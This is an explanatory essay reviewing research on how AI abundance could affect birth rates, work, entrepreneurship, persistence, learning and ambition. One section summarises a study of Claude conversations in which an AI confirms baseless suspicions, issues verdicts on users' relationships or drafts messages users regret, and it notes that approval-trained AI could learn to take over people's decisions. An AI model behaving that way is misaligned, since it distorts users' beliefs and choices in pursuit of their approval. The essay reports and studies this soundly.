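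Technology that let women have children safely at 55 would help more people, including those who met a partner late or spent their thirties in insecure work. But some couples who now have a child at 38 because time is running out might put it off indefinitely. Artificial wombs would spare women pregnancy and birth, which some now avoid by having no children or only one. They wouldn't shorten the roughly twenty years it takes to raise a child, though, so they would do little for people who don't want to be parents.

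Longer lives would delay a decline in population without stopping it. Suppose women have 1.4 children each, generations are 30 years apart, and everybody lives to 80. If people lived to 160 instead but had the same number of children, the population would eventually be about four times as large at any given date, because the old people still alive would belong to larger generations. It would still shrink by a third every 30 years, but would reach each size about a century later. If nobody ever died, the population would level off at about three times the size of the first generation, because each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and 1 + ⅔ + ⁴⁄₉ and so on adds up to 3. Even rare fatal accidents would eventually make it shrink.

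Longer lives would prevent the decline only if people also stayed fertile longer and still wanted children. At 1.4 children per woman, seven women in ten would need to have one more child in their additional decades. An eighty-year-old couple with the health of thirty-year-olds might enjoy raising a second family, or they might feel that they had already done it. In Yango's model, longer lives reduce births.

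### Groups that keep having children

Selection could raise fertility even if most people never changed their minds. Suppose a religious group makes up 1 per cent of a population and doubles each generation, while everybody else shrinks to 65 per cent of their previous number. The ratio of the group to the rest then roughly triples each generation (2 ÷ 0.65 is about 3.1). The group's share rises to 3, 9, 23 and then 48 per cent, passing half after just over four generations, or about 120 years. The total population falls to a third of its original size before it starts to grow again. A group that began at 0.1 per cent would need only about two more generations to reach half.

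This assumes that every child stays in the group. If some leave and have as few children as everybody else, the result changes a great deal:

| Children who leave | Group's size after one generation | Share of population after four generations | When the group reaches half | Lowest total population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.0 | 48% | Just over 4 generations | 34% of the original |
| 20% | × 1.6 | 24% | About 6 generations | 26% |
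| 40% | × 1.2 | 9% | Never (levels off at 41%) | 14% |
| 50% | × 1.0 | 5% | Never (levels off at 26%) | Levels off at 4% |
| 60% | × 0.8 | 2% | Never | Falls towards zero |

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a group with no recruits from outside grows only if the share of children who stay, multiplied by the number of daughters per woman, is greater than 1. Recruits help, but sometimes too little to prevent decline. In one of the paper's examples, women in the group have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. Four fifths of the group's children stay, and a quarter of other people's children join. The whole population still shrinks by a little over 1 per cent per generation.

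They were responding partly to Jason Collins and Lionel Page, who argued in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019) that United Nations forecasts leave out selection. People from large families tend to have more children, for genetic or cultural reasons, and they make up a growing share of each generation. Collins and Page therefore expect fertility in rich countries to rise again and world population to exceed the forecasts.

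Arenberg and colleagues object that in this model a generation's fertility depends only on the fertility of the one before. Norms, schooling and contraception have no effect in it, so it implies that births should have been rising in rich countries, where they have been falling for half a century. Fertility has also fallen in groups with many children. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries that Arenberg and colleagues examined, and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women. Among both religious and non-religious Americans, completed fertility was about 20 per cent lower for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

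A rough calculation shows how weak ordinary selection could be. In the table of family sizes, women in the later generation have 1.3 children on average, but children come from families with an average of 1.9, because large families contribute more children. American and Israeli studies that Nakakuni and colleagues cite link each additional sibling a mother has to only 0.04 to 0.06 more children of her own. At 0.05, the difference of 0.6 between the two averages means selection would raise fertility by about 0.03 children per woman each generation. Fertility in advanced economies recently fell by eight times that amount in only twenty years.

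Collins and Page may still be right in the very long run. Until recently, people had children for many practical reasons, so family size was a poor guide to how much they wanted children. AI abundance would remove most of those reasons. The people who still had large families would mainly be those who loved raising children or whose faith required it, and if they reliably passed on that love or faith, selection would become stronger. We know too little about how reliably they would do so to say whether this would take five generations or fifty.

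The economist Robin Hanson has described several possible outcomes of low birth rates. In one, world population falls for generations, and innovation nearly stops because there are fewer inventors and smaller markets. Insular groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have been doubling roughly every twenty years, eventually replace today's dominant culture with their own. In another, machines as capable as people arrive first and keep the economy growing without human births. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains, which can multiply far faster than families. An older essay, *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), treats the present combination of wealth and small families as temporary, because descendants who want more offspring eventually outnumber the rest and population growth pushes incomes back towards subsistence.

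The Amish scenario depends on the group keeping most of its children for a century or more, and AI abundance would affect whether it can. Young people who leave such a group often have little schooling and no money, so a guaranteed income would make leaving much easier. AI companions could also replace some of the company they lose. But the same income would pay for larger families and free the group's adults from working among outsiders, so the group could cut itself off more completely. With the numbers in the table, the group would never become a majority if the share who leave rose from 20 to 40 per cent.

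## Wealth, comfort and ambition

Even if births recovered, people living in comfort might still attempt less than their grandparents did. Ambition is harder to measure than fertility, so researchers rely on proxies.

Hours of paid work are the easiest sign of ambition to measure, but they leave out unpaid effort and don't distinguish between jobs. A warehouse worker who drops shifts to train as a nurse is working fewer paid hours but aiming higher. Counts of new businesses don't distinguish a vending machine business from a rocket company, and they leave out ambitious people who work for somebody else. Research budgets show how much a society spends on discovery, but not how bold the research is. Long public projects, such as a high-speed railway or a Moon landing, are the closest measure of collective ambition, but there are too few of them for good statistics. A country may also build less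 because permits take longer, even if its people want new things as much as ever.

### Working less

Most of the good evidence concerns hours and earnings. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared about 201,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64, using the same method as the study of births. Winning a million kronor (about $140,000) lowered yearly earnings by about 5.5 per cent, almost at once and for more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 hours a week less, and the share with earnings from work fell by about two percentage points. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employer, occupation or industry more often, so most seem to have stayed in the same job and worked slightly shorter hours.

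Americans responded more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000 in a lottery, and compared them with people who won later. Winners' earnings fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11 per cent. For every extra $100,000 of wealth, households earned about $2,300 less a year.

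Spreading a prize over the rest of the winner's life makes it comparable to a basic income. A 44-year-old who expects to live to 80 and earns 2.5 per cent interest can draw about $4,070 a year from $100,000, so the fall in earnings is a little over half of the extra income. The study's own estimate, which allows for winners of different ages, is a fall of about 50 cents for every extra dollar. Households in the top quarter by income earned $3,100 a year less for every $100,000 won, compared with $1,300 less in the bottom quarter.

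Suppose AI gave everyone who earns $40,000 another $40,000 a year. At the American rate, they would earn about $20,000 less. The Swedish rate is much lower. Lifetime earnings fell by 17 per cent of the extra money for a winner aged 20 and by 4 per cent for one aged 60, so a 20-year-old Swede would earn about $7,000 less. Neither rate would end paid work. But the median American prize was worth only about $1,900 a year, so applying these results to $40,000 a year is a large extrapolation. Winners could also still earn their old wage, and if AI lowered wages, people would have a further reason to stop working.

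The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie claimed in the 1890s that a great fortune deadens an heir's talents and energies. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) tested part of this claim with tax returns from before and after people inherited. Single people who received about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who received less than $25,000. There was weaker evidence that heirs who kept working worked less.

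A fourfold difference can still leave most heirs in work, and leaving a job is a poor measure of deadened talent. IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* notes that unexpected inheritances can have a large effect on early retirement. Golosov and colleagues found a similar effect among lottery winners aged 62 to 64, who became about five percentage points more likely to stop work for every $100,000 they won. Someone who retires at 63 instead of 65 gives up two years of work, but they may have lost their ambition long before, or they may be about to write a book.

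### A monthly income

The closest thing to an AI dividend is a trial that Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

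According to figures revised in September 2025, recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked one to two hours a week less. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners, who were not paid directly, cut their hours by about as much. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the estimates rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

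The effect grew during the trial and may have shrunk near the end, when recipients also did more to look for work. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them good reason to stay close to the job market. A permanent income might therefore reduce work more.

Smaller trials have had better results for employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 122 American schemes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In the 30 that had random assignment and published results on jobs, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four largest, they lowered it by 3.2 points, so the other 26 averaged a rise of about 1.4 points.

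The large trials deserve more weight. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer, too few to detect a change of two or three points reliably, and on average 37 per cent of participants dropped out. In the trial that Vivalt and colleagues studied, 96 per cent answered the final survey, but the Los Angeles pilot lost 55 per cent of its sample despite having 3,202 recipients. Corinth and Mayhew also note that even the best trials took place during the pandemic or soon after it, and that none tested a permanent income for a whole country.

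### Aiming lower

Someone who works an hour less may have the same goals as before. Changes in the kind of work people choose are better evidence about ambition, but that evidence is mixed.

Among American lottery winners who stayed in work, an extra $10,000 a year of unearned income raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying employer by 2.2 percentage points and lowered the chance of moving to a higher-paying one by 2.1 points. Both are relative changes of about a tenth. Golosov and colleagues think that winners gave up pay for more pleasant jobs. Tax records can't show what those jobs were like, so a winner who left a bank might have gone to a research charity or to a quieter office.

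Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality, including training, promotion prospects and satisfaction, and could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 60 cents. Recipients were more likely to be looking for a job but sent fewer applications, and the jobs they applied for were much like everybody else's. They were a little more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work, but that difference disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had tested. Some younger recipients may have studied more, but education did not clearly increase overall.

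So a guaranteed income didn't noticeably lower people's aims, and it didn't free many of them to pursue higher ones either. Three years may be too short for the second result to mean much, since some goals, such as becoming a doctor, take far longer.

### Starting a business

Money could encourage enterprise by paying for equipment and making failure less frightening. It could also make the profits seem less worth the trouble.

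Golosov and colleagues found that an extra $100,000 in lottery winnings made American employees about half a percentage point, or 14 per cent, more likely to start working for themselves with profits of $15,000 or less, which is about what a full-time worker earns on the federal minimum wage. It had no effect on the number who started a more profitable business. Poorer winners, who should have needed the capital most, responded no more than richer ones, which suggests that many new owners wanted a pleasant way to work rather than a growing company. In Sweden, winning a million kronor reduced income from self-employment by 7.7 per cent of its average.

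The monthly payments made recipients more likely to have an idea for a business and more willing to take financial risks, according to OpenResearch, the non-profit organisation behind the study. At the end of the trial, 63 per cent of recipients had a business idea, compared with 57 per cent of the control group. The average effect on starting a business was close to zero, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points, and the effect seemed to be growing by the third year.

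The transfers may have led some groups to start more businesses. OpenResearch's *How Unconditional Cash Transfers Filled The Gap* reports that by the third year, Black recipients were nine percentage points more likely than Black members of the control group to have started or helped start a business. OpenResearch reports elsewhere that the difference for women was five points. These comparisons were exploratory, and if researchers look at enough groups, a few will show an increase by chance. The increases are still plausible, because Black entrepreneurs have more trouble getting loans.

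The best evidence that money can lead people to start serious businesses comes from Spain. About three quarters of Spaniards play the national Christmas lottery, and each number is usually sold at a single outlet, so thousands of people in one area win together. In *How Do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship?*, Bermejo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) compared provinces that had spent similar amounts on tickets, so chance determined which of them won. An extra €3,760 of disposable income per head increased the number of new firms by about 13 per cent. Existing firms did not grow, but the new ones were larger, more profitable and survived longer than firms founded elsewhere in the same year.

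The effect was strongest where credit was scarce and in industries that depend on outside finance, so a lack of money had probably been holding some founders back. But the figures are for whole provinces, so they don't show how many founders had won anything. Bermejo and colleagues also suggest that a strong local job market made self-employment safer, because anyone who failed could easily find a job. AI abundance would supply the capital, and a guaranteed income might replace the job as a safety net.

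Several studies found that heirs were more likely to start businesses, but the inheritance may not be the reason. Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi found that Americans who would inherit later were already more likely to start one. Heirs may be more enterprising, or have more enterprising parents. In Denmark, Steffen Andersen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found that businesses started after a windfall inheritance did worse than similar businesses.

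### Games and young men's hours

Better entertainment can reduce work even if nobody gets richer. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* reports that American men aged 21 to 30 increased their computer leisure, which includes gaming, by 60 per cent, or 2.7 hours a week, between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017. They were also working less, so the economists had to determine whether games had drawn them away from work or filled time they already had free.

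*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* examines how people spent extra leisure when the Great Recession cut working hours by different amounts in different states and industries. For young men, each 1 per cent of additional leisure went with about 2.5 per cent more computer time. At that rate, the extra leisure they had by 2014–2017 would have raised their computer time by 22 per cent, but it rose by 60 per cent. The paper attributes the other 38 percentage points to better games and computers, and estimates that these improvements cut young men's working hours by 2.2 per cent, nearly half of the decline in that period. The improvements had no such effect on older men.

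The method counts any general change in taste as better technology, so a fashion for gaming would look the same as an improvement in games. The loss is also modest, at less than an hour in a 40-hour week. The 2.5 estimate should concern anyone thinking about AI. If it held for much larger changes in leisure, a young man whose leisure grew by half would spend about 20 hours a week on the computer, up from about 7. That need not mean lower ambition, since some people pursue very hard goals inside games, but pursuing those goals seldom produces anything that lasts outside the games.

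### The argument that comfort breeds stagnation

Lottery winners live in societies where most people still have to work. Writers have long argued that widespread comfort changes society itself.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that nearly every American was ambitious but hardly any had great ambitions. He thought that people in a society of equals have to advance by small steps past many rivals, and get used to wanting small things. He also feared a mild form of despotism, in which a government takes such thorough care of people's needs and pleasures that they gradually stop using their own will. An AI system that anticipated every want could provide this kind of care far better than any official of the 1840s.

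Francis Fukuyama gave the argument a psychological basis in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). The "last man" is Friedrich Nietzsche's figure of a person who wants only comfort and safety. Fukuyama argued that people also want recognition, and that liberal democracy satisfies most of them by recognising them as equals but frustrates anyone who wants to be superior. He thought business, science and sport could absorb much of this drive, but warned that people might rebel against peace and prosperity out of boredom. His theory therefore allows for abundance to make a society either listless or restless.

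Two later books apply the idea to the United States. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The Complacent Class* (2017) that Americans have come to avoid change, and points out that they move between states less often, start fewer companies and increasingly live among people like themselves. The columnist Ross Douthat, in *The Decadent Society* (2020), describes a rich civilisation that has stalled, with slow growth, few children, deadlocked politics and many remakes of old films. Cowen expected the calm to end in upheaval, while Douthat thought decadence could last a long time.

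Neither book isolates the effect of comfort. They show that several things declined in a rich country, and each decline has other possible causes.

### What the indicators measure

New firms fell from around 13 per cent of American firms in the early 1980s to around 8 per cent in the 2010s. *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin) attributes roughly two thirds of this fall to slower growth in the number of workers. For example, if existing firms together lose 2 per cent of their jobs each year and the workforce grows by 2.5 per cent, new firms have to employ about 4.5 per cent of workers. If the workforce grows by only 0.5 per cent, they have to employ 2.5 per cent. Business formation then falls by almost half, even if people are just as willing to start firms. On this account, low birth rates cause part of the apparent loss of ambition, rather than comfort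 causing both.

The trend has also reversed. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023. Many of these businesses will never employ anyone, but Ryan Decker and John Haltiwanger found that the surge was followed by an increase in new employers. The surge began in 2020, when Americans were losing jobs, working from home and receiving emergency payments, so its cause is uncertain. But if Americans had been losing the will to start businesses for forty years, they probably would not have regained it in a few months.

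Migration between US states fell by about half between 1991 and 2011. Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl argue that the decline happened because jobs in different places have become more alike and people can now learn about a city without living there first. People who stay put because they would gain nothing by moving are not complacent. High housing costs have kept other people out of the most productive cities, however ambitious they were.

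US spending on research and development rose from just over 2 per cent of national income in the late 1970s to about 3.5 per cent in the early 2020s. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Slower progress per researcher is a problem, but the growth in research effort suggests that people haven't stopped trying.

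Scientists might be choosing safer projects. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. They call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline came from faulty records. A paper whose references are missing from the database looks highly disruptive, and such gaps are more common among older papers. The evidence that scientists have grown more cautious is therefore weak.

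Public building fits the complacency argument best. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the real cost of a mile of American interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and materials explained little of the rise, but higher incomes and house prices statistically accounted for about half. The increase also coincided with citizens gaining more power to challenge projects. Richer people seem to have had more to protect and better means of protecting it. AI abundance could make this worse by giving everyone more property to defend and AI that can draft their objections.

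### Affluence as a source of invention

The psychologist Nicolas Baumard argues almost the opposite of Tocqueville in *Psychological Origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2019). He draws on life history theory, which biologists use to explain why animals in dangerous surroundings mature early and take quick rewards, while those in safer ones can wait. Eighteenth-century Britain was richer than almost any earlier society, and Baumard proposes that this wealth made its people more patient, optimistic and curious, and that more of them therefore spent years on inventions that might never pay.

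The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article together with replies. Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann used historical data to test the idea that wealth leads to slower lives, which in turn lead to invention, and found little support for it. Rising living standards did precede invention, but the reverse was also true. Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues accepted that slower lives could explain many small improvements, but argued that they could not explain major inventions, which became less frequent after the Industrial Revolution.

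The Dutch are another difficulty, because they were richer than the British for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries but did not industrialise first. The historian Robert Allen argues that Britain led because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there before it did elsewhere. If Allen is right, Britain's inventors were responding to high wages, not to comfort.

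Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that people in richer countries tend to be more patient. But patience also makes countries richer, because patient people save and study more. Baumard's idea is most plausible for people escaping real hardship. It fits people who are already secure less well than it fits the American recipients of $1,000 a month, who became more willing to take risks. AI abundance might therefore raise ambition in poor countries but do little for it, or even lower it, in rich ones.

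In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that whether incomes are rising matters more than how high they are. He thinks people judge their lives against their own past and their neighbours. When most people are doing better than they used to, they worry less about who is ahead and become more tolerant, democratic and willing to give others a chance. When incomes stall, they become defensive, even in a rich country. His historical cases mostly fit, but he acknowledges that the United States became more generous during the Great Depression. On this view, the danger with AI would come after the boom, when everyone was rich but incomes had stopped rising.

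### The mice of Universe 25

People who fear abundance often cite an experiment with mice. In July 1968, John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square, which he called Universe 25. They had unlimited food and water, and nest boxes for 3,840 animals. They faced no predators and little disease, and they could not leave.

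After the first litters, the population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620. Growth then slowed, and the population peaked at 2,200 after a year and a half. By then many males were fighting or had withdrawn, and mothers were attacking or abandoning their young. Some males only ate, slept and groomed themselves, and Calhoun called them the "beautiful ones". No mouse born after about day 600 survived, and the colony died out.

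Calhoun himself drew the parallel with humanity in *Death Squared* (1973). But his mice had unlimited food from the first day, and they bred as fast as they could while they also had room, so abundance alone can't explain why they stopped. The pen had become crowded, with more than 300 mice per square metre of floor at the peak. In the wild, young mice that find no place in a group leave, but these had to stay, and Calhoun thought constant contact and conflict prevented them from learning to court and raise young. When a colleague moved some of them to uncrowded pens, they still hardly bred.

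The experiment had no comparison colony with the same food and an exit, so it couldn't separate the effects of plenty from those of confinement. It used a single inbred strain and was run only once. People in rich countries have fewer children mainly because they prevent pregnancies, and almost all their children survive. A shrinking human population also has more space per person each year, the opposite of what happened in the pen. When the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put people in crowded rooms in the 1970s, he found no general ill effects, though his volunteers could leave after a few hours.

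Part of Calhoun's explanation was that the mouse colony had more young adults than social roles for them to fill. AI that did most of the work could create a similar shortage for people, even without crowding, but people, unlike mice, can invent new roles for themselves.

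## What happens to effort when AI does the work

Lottery winners work less because they need the pay less. AI could also reduce effort among people who are no richer. An assistant may do a task for them, their skills may fade from lack of use, or they may see little point in attempting something a machine does better.

Suppose someone values the result of a task at *v*, the enjoyment of doing it at *j* and the skill they would gain at *s*, and the effort costs them *c*. Without AI, they do the task if

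*v* + *j* + *s* > *c*

If AI can produce the same result at a price *a*, they can have *v* either way, so they do the task themselves only if

*j* + *s* + *a* > *c*

With *v* at 10, *j* at 2, *s* at 3 and *c* at 8, they would do the task themselves without AI but leave it to a free AI. They gain by using the AI, which is worth 10 to them, compared with 7 for doing the task themselves. With cheap AI, wanting the result is no longer a reason to make an effort. People then work only for enjoyment or skill, and AI may change how much they get of either.

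### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on right answers.

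| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others | Effect on solving, in standard deviations | Effect on skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 | +0.27 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 | +0.42 |

The first experiment probably overstates the damage. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. As a result, 97 per cent of the AI group stayed in the sample, compared with 74 per cent of the others. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to avoid this, and the effects were less than half as large.

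In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the control group, which never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI. The few who had it but said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, although all the groups had done about equally well on a pretest of three easy fraction problems. They probably differed from the others in some way the pretest did not measure, such as how much they cared about the task.

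Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds find ordinary effort slow, which would raise *c* in the formula. Each task they hand to AI would then make the next one feel harder to do alone. However, the experiments lasted about fifteen minutes and tested people immediately, so the effect might disappear by the next morning or build up over years. Participants were also paid a flat $2.60, and someone who gives up on a fraction problem for that fee might still persist with something that matters to them.

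### Learning with AI

AI helped students learn in an experiment that gave them a reason to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and they also wrote better essays unaided. They rated the studying as 11 per cent more enjoyable.

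Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The benefit faded among those who had it write their essay, but they made up only 9 per cent of users, or about seven people.

These students knew they would be tested and that their scores would affect their earnings, so *s* was high. The people solving fractions earned nothing by getting better at them. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but both results make sense if people learn from AI when they expect to need what they learn. AI abundance would give them less reason to expect that, because a machine would nearly always be available to do the work.

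Other studies also found mixed effects on later performance. Contractor and Reyes cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. They also cite Autor and colleagues, who found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Bastani and colleagues found that practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later performance, though a version that offered hints did less harm.

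*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. Under AI abundance, help would cost almost nothing.

Finished work may not show how much a person has learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and noted that two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted program. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to select people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem for whole societies. Small experiments can measure whether people are gaining skills, but data on everyday AI use mostly show people applying skills they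 already had. A generation could be learning less for years before anyone noticed, though there is no proof that this is happening.

### Enjoying the work

AI made studying more enjoyable for the undergraduates, but it may make creative work less enjoyable. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) compared people's feelings about creative work with and without AI in three experiments with 651 British and American participants. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, was significantly lower for AI-assisted work. Participants also felt that this work expressed less of themselves and reported more guilt and shame. Some may have used AI for pieces they already cared less about, and the ratings don't show that participants went on to create less.

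Carson and colleagues also cite research by Wu and colleagues, who found that people's motivation fell more and their boredom rose more after working with AI than after working without it. The division of labour may explain some of this. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people can become less satisfied and produce worse work if they have only a passive role in the early creative stages, and strong writers may be affected most.

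AI can also make people more ambitious, as when a developer hands over ten small tasks in order to start one large project. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 per cent described work that had previously been beyond their reach. The survey covered what AI had made possible, so it could easily have missed things the developers had stopped attempting. Still, it suggests that AI makes some projects feasible for the first time, which the formula leaves out.

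### Handing over decisions

Some people ask AI to make personal decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. A conversation with an AI may distort someone's view of reality, for example if the AI confirms a baseless suspicion that colleagues are spying on them. It may distort their value judgements if they let the AI decide whether their partner is a bad person. It may also distort their actions, for example if they send their partner a message the AI wrote, even though it does not reflect their own values.

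An AI model rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers mainly measured potential because they usually couldn't observe users' real values or what they did afterwards. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

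Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600 they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. Most users in the worrying conversations had asked for verdicts or scripts, and few objected to what they got.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Approval was below average when users had come to regret their actions, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. Companies train assistants on people's preferences, so an AI that learned only from immediate approval might learn to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of program that scores answers during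 training and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

One week of separate conversations can't show whether people become more dependent over time, what they do after logging off, or what they would have done without AI. Someone who lets Claude write a difficult message might otherwise have sent a worse one. The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe cases occurred at random, a user who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one with severe potential to distort reality. If the same few people kept having such conversations, far fewer users would be affected, but each would be at greater risk.

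The severity ratings are imprecise too. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Among conversations that users chose to rate, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users who gave ratings may also have changed.

The study provides little evidence about ambition. A person who stops writing songs because AI writes better ones may have no false beliefs and be acting on their own values. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

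### When a machine does it better

AI that outperforms people can discourage even those who never use it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October 2026, soon after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Almost 70 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

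Several written answers concern long projects. One respondent had been put off at least two projects by the fear of spending two months on a problem that AI would solve in one attempt. Another worried about staying motivated for work that takes years. Long projects are most at risk because AI has more time to solve the problem first. If AI has a 3 per cent chance each month of solving a given problem, a three-month project has a 91 per cent chance of finishing before AI does, a two-year project 48 per cent, and a five-year project 16 per cent.

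Other respondents had benefited. One could work on several projects at once, and another was relaxed about AI because they had always mainly wanted to know the answer. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), an established mathematician, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at that stage of a career.

Brandenberger and colleagues describe their survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions. The 70 per cent also includes people worried about jobs and funding. AI abundance would make a salary less important, and mathematicians without a post could keep working at home. They would still have less chance of being first to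 prove something.

Pay mattered less to the hobbyists who used decomp.dev, a site for rebuilding the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game, and AI has made the work much faster. In October 2026 the site announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, 404 Media reported. Hobbyists can still rebuild games, but some may have cared more about working together than about the finished code. One site is weak evidence, though, and its users may have moved on to other difficult projects.

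Professional players of the board game Go have had superhuman rivals for longer. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using another superhuman program, KataGo, to compare each move with the best one available. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, but rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

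Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the moves that first departed from known sequences were 0.61 points worse than other moves on an index based on the chance of winning. Afterwards, these moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.10 points.

Memorising the AI's moves could explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. Quality rose even among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from the AI's choice. It also rose after move 20, when almost every game had reached a position that players had never seen before, and in replies to opponents who had strayed from the AI's best line. The study has no comparison group, but AI is the most likely cause because the sharp improvement followed decades of little change.

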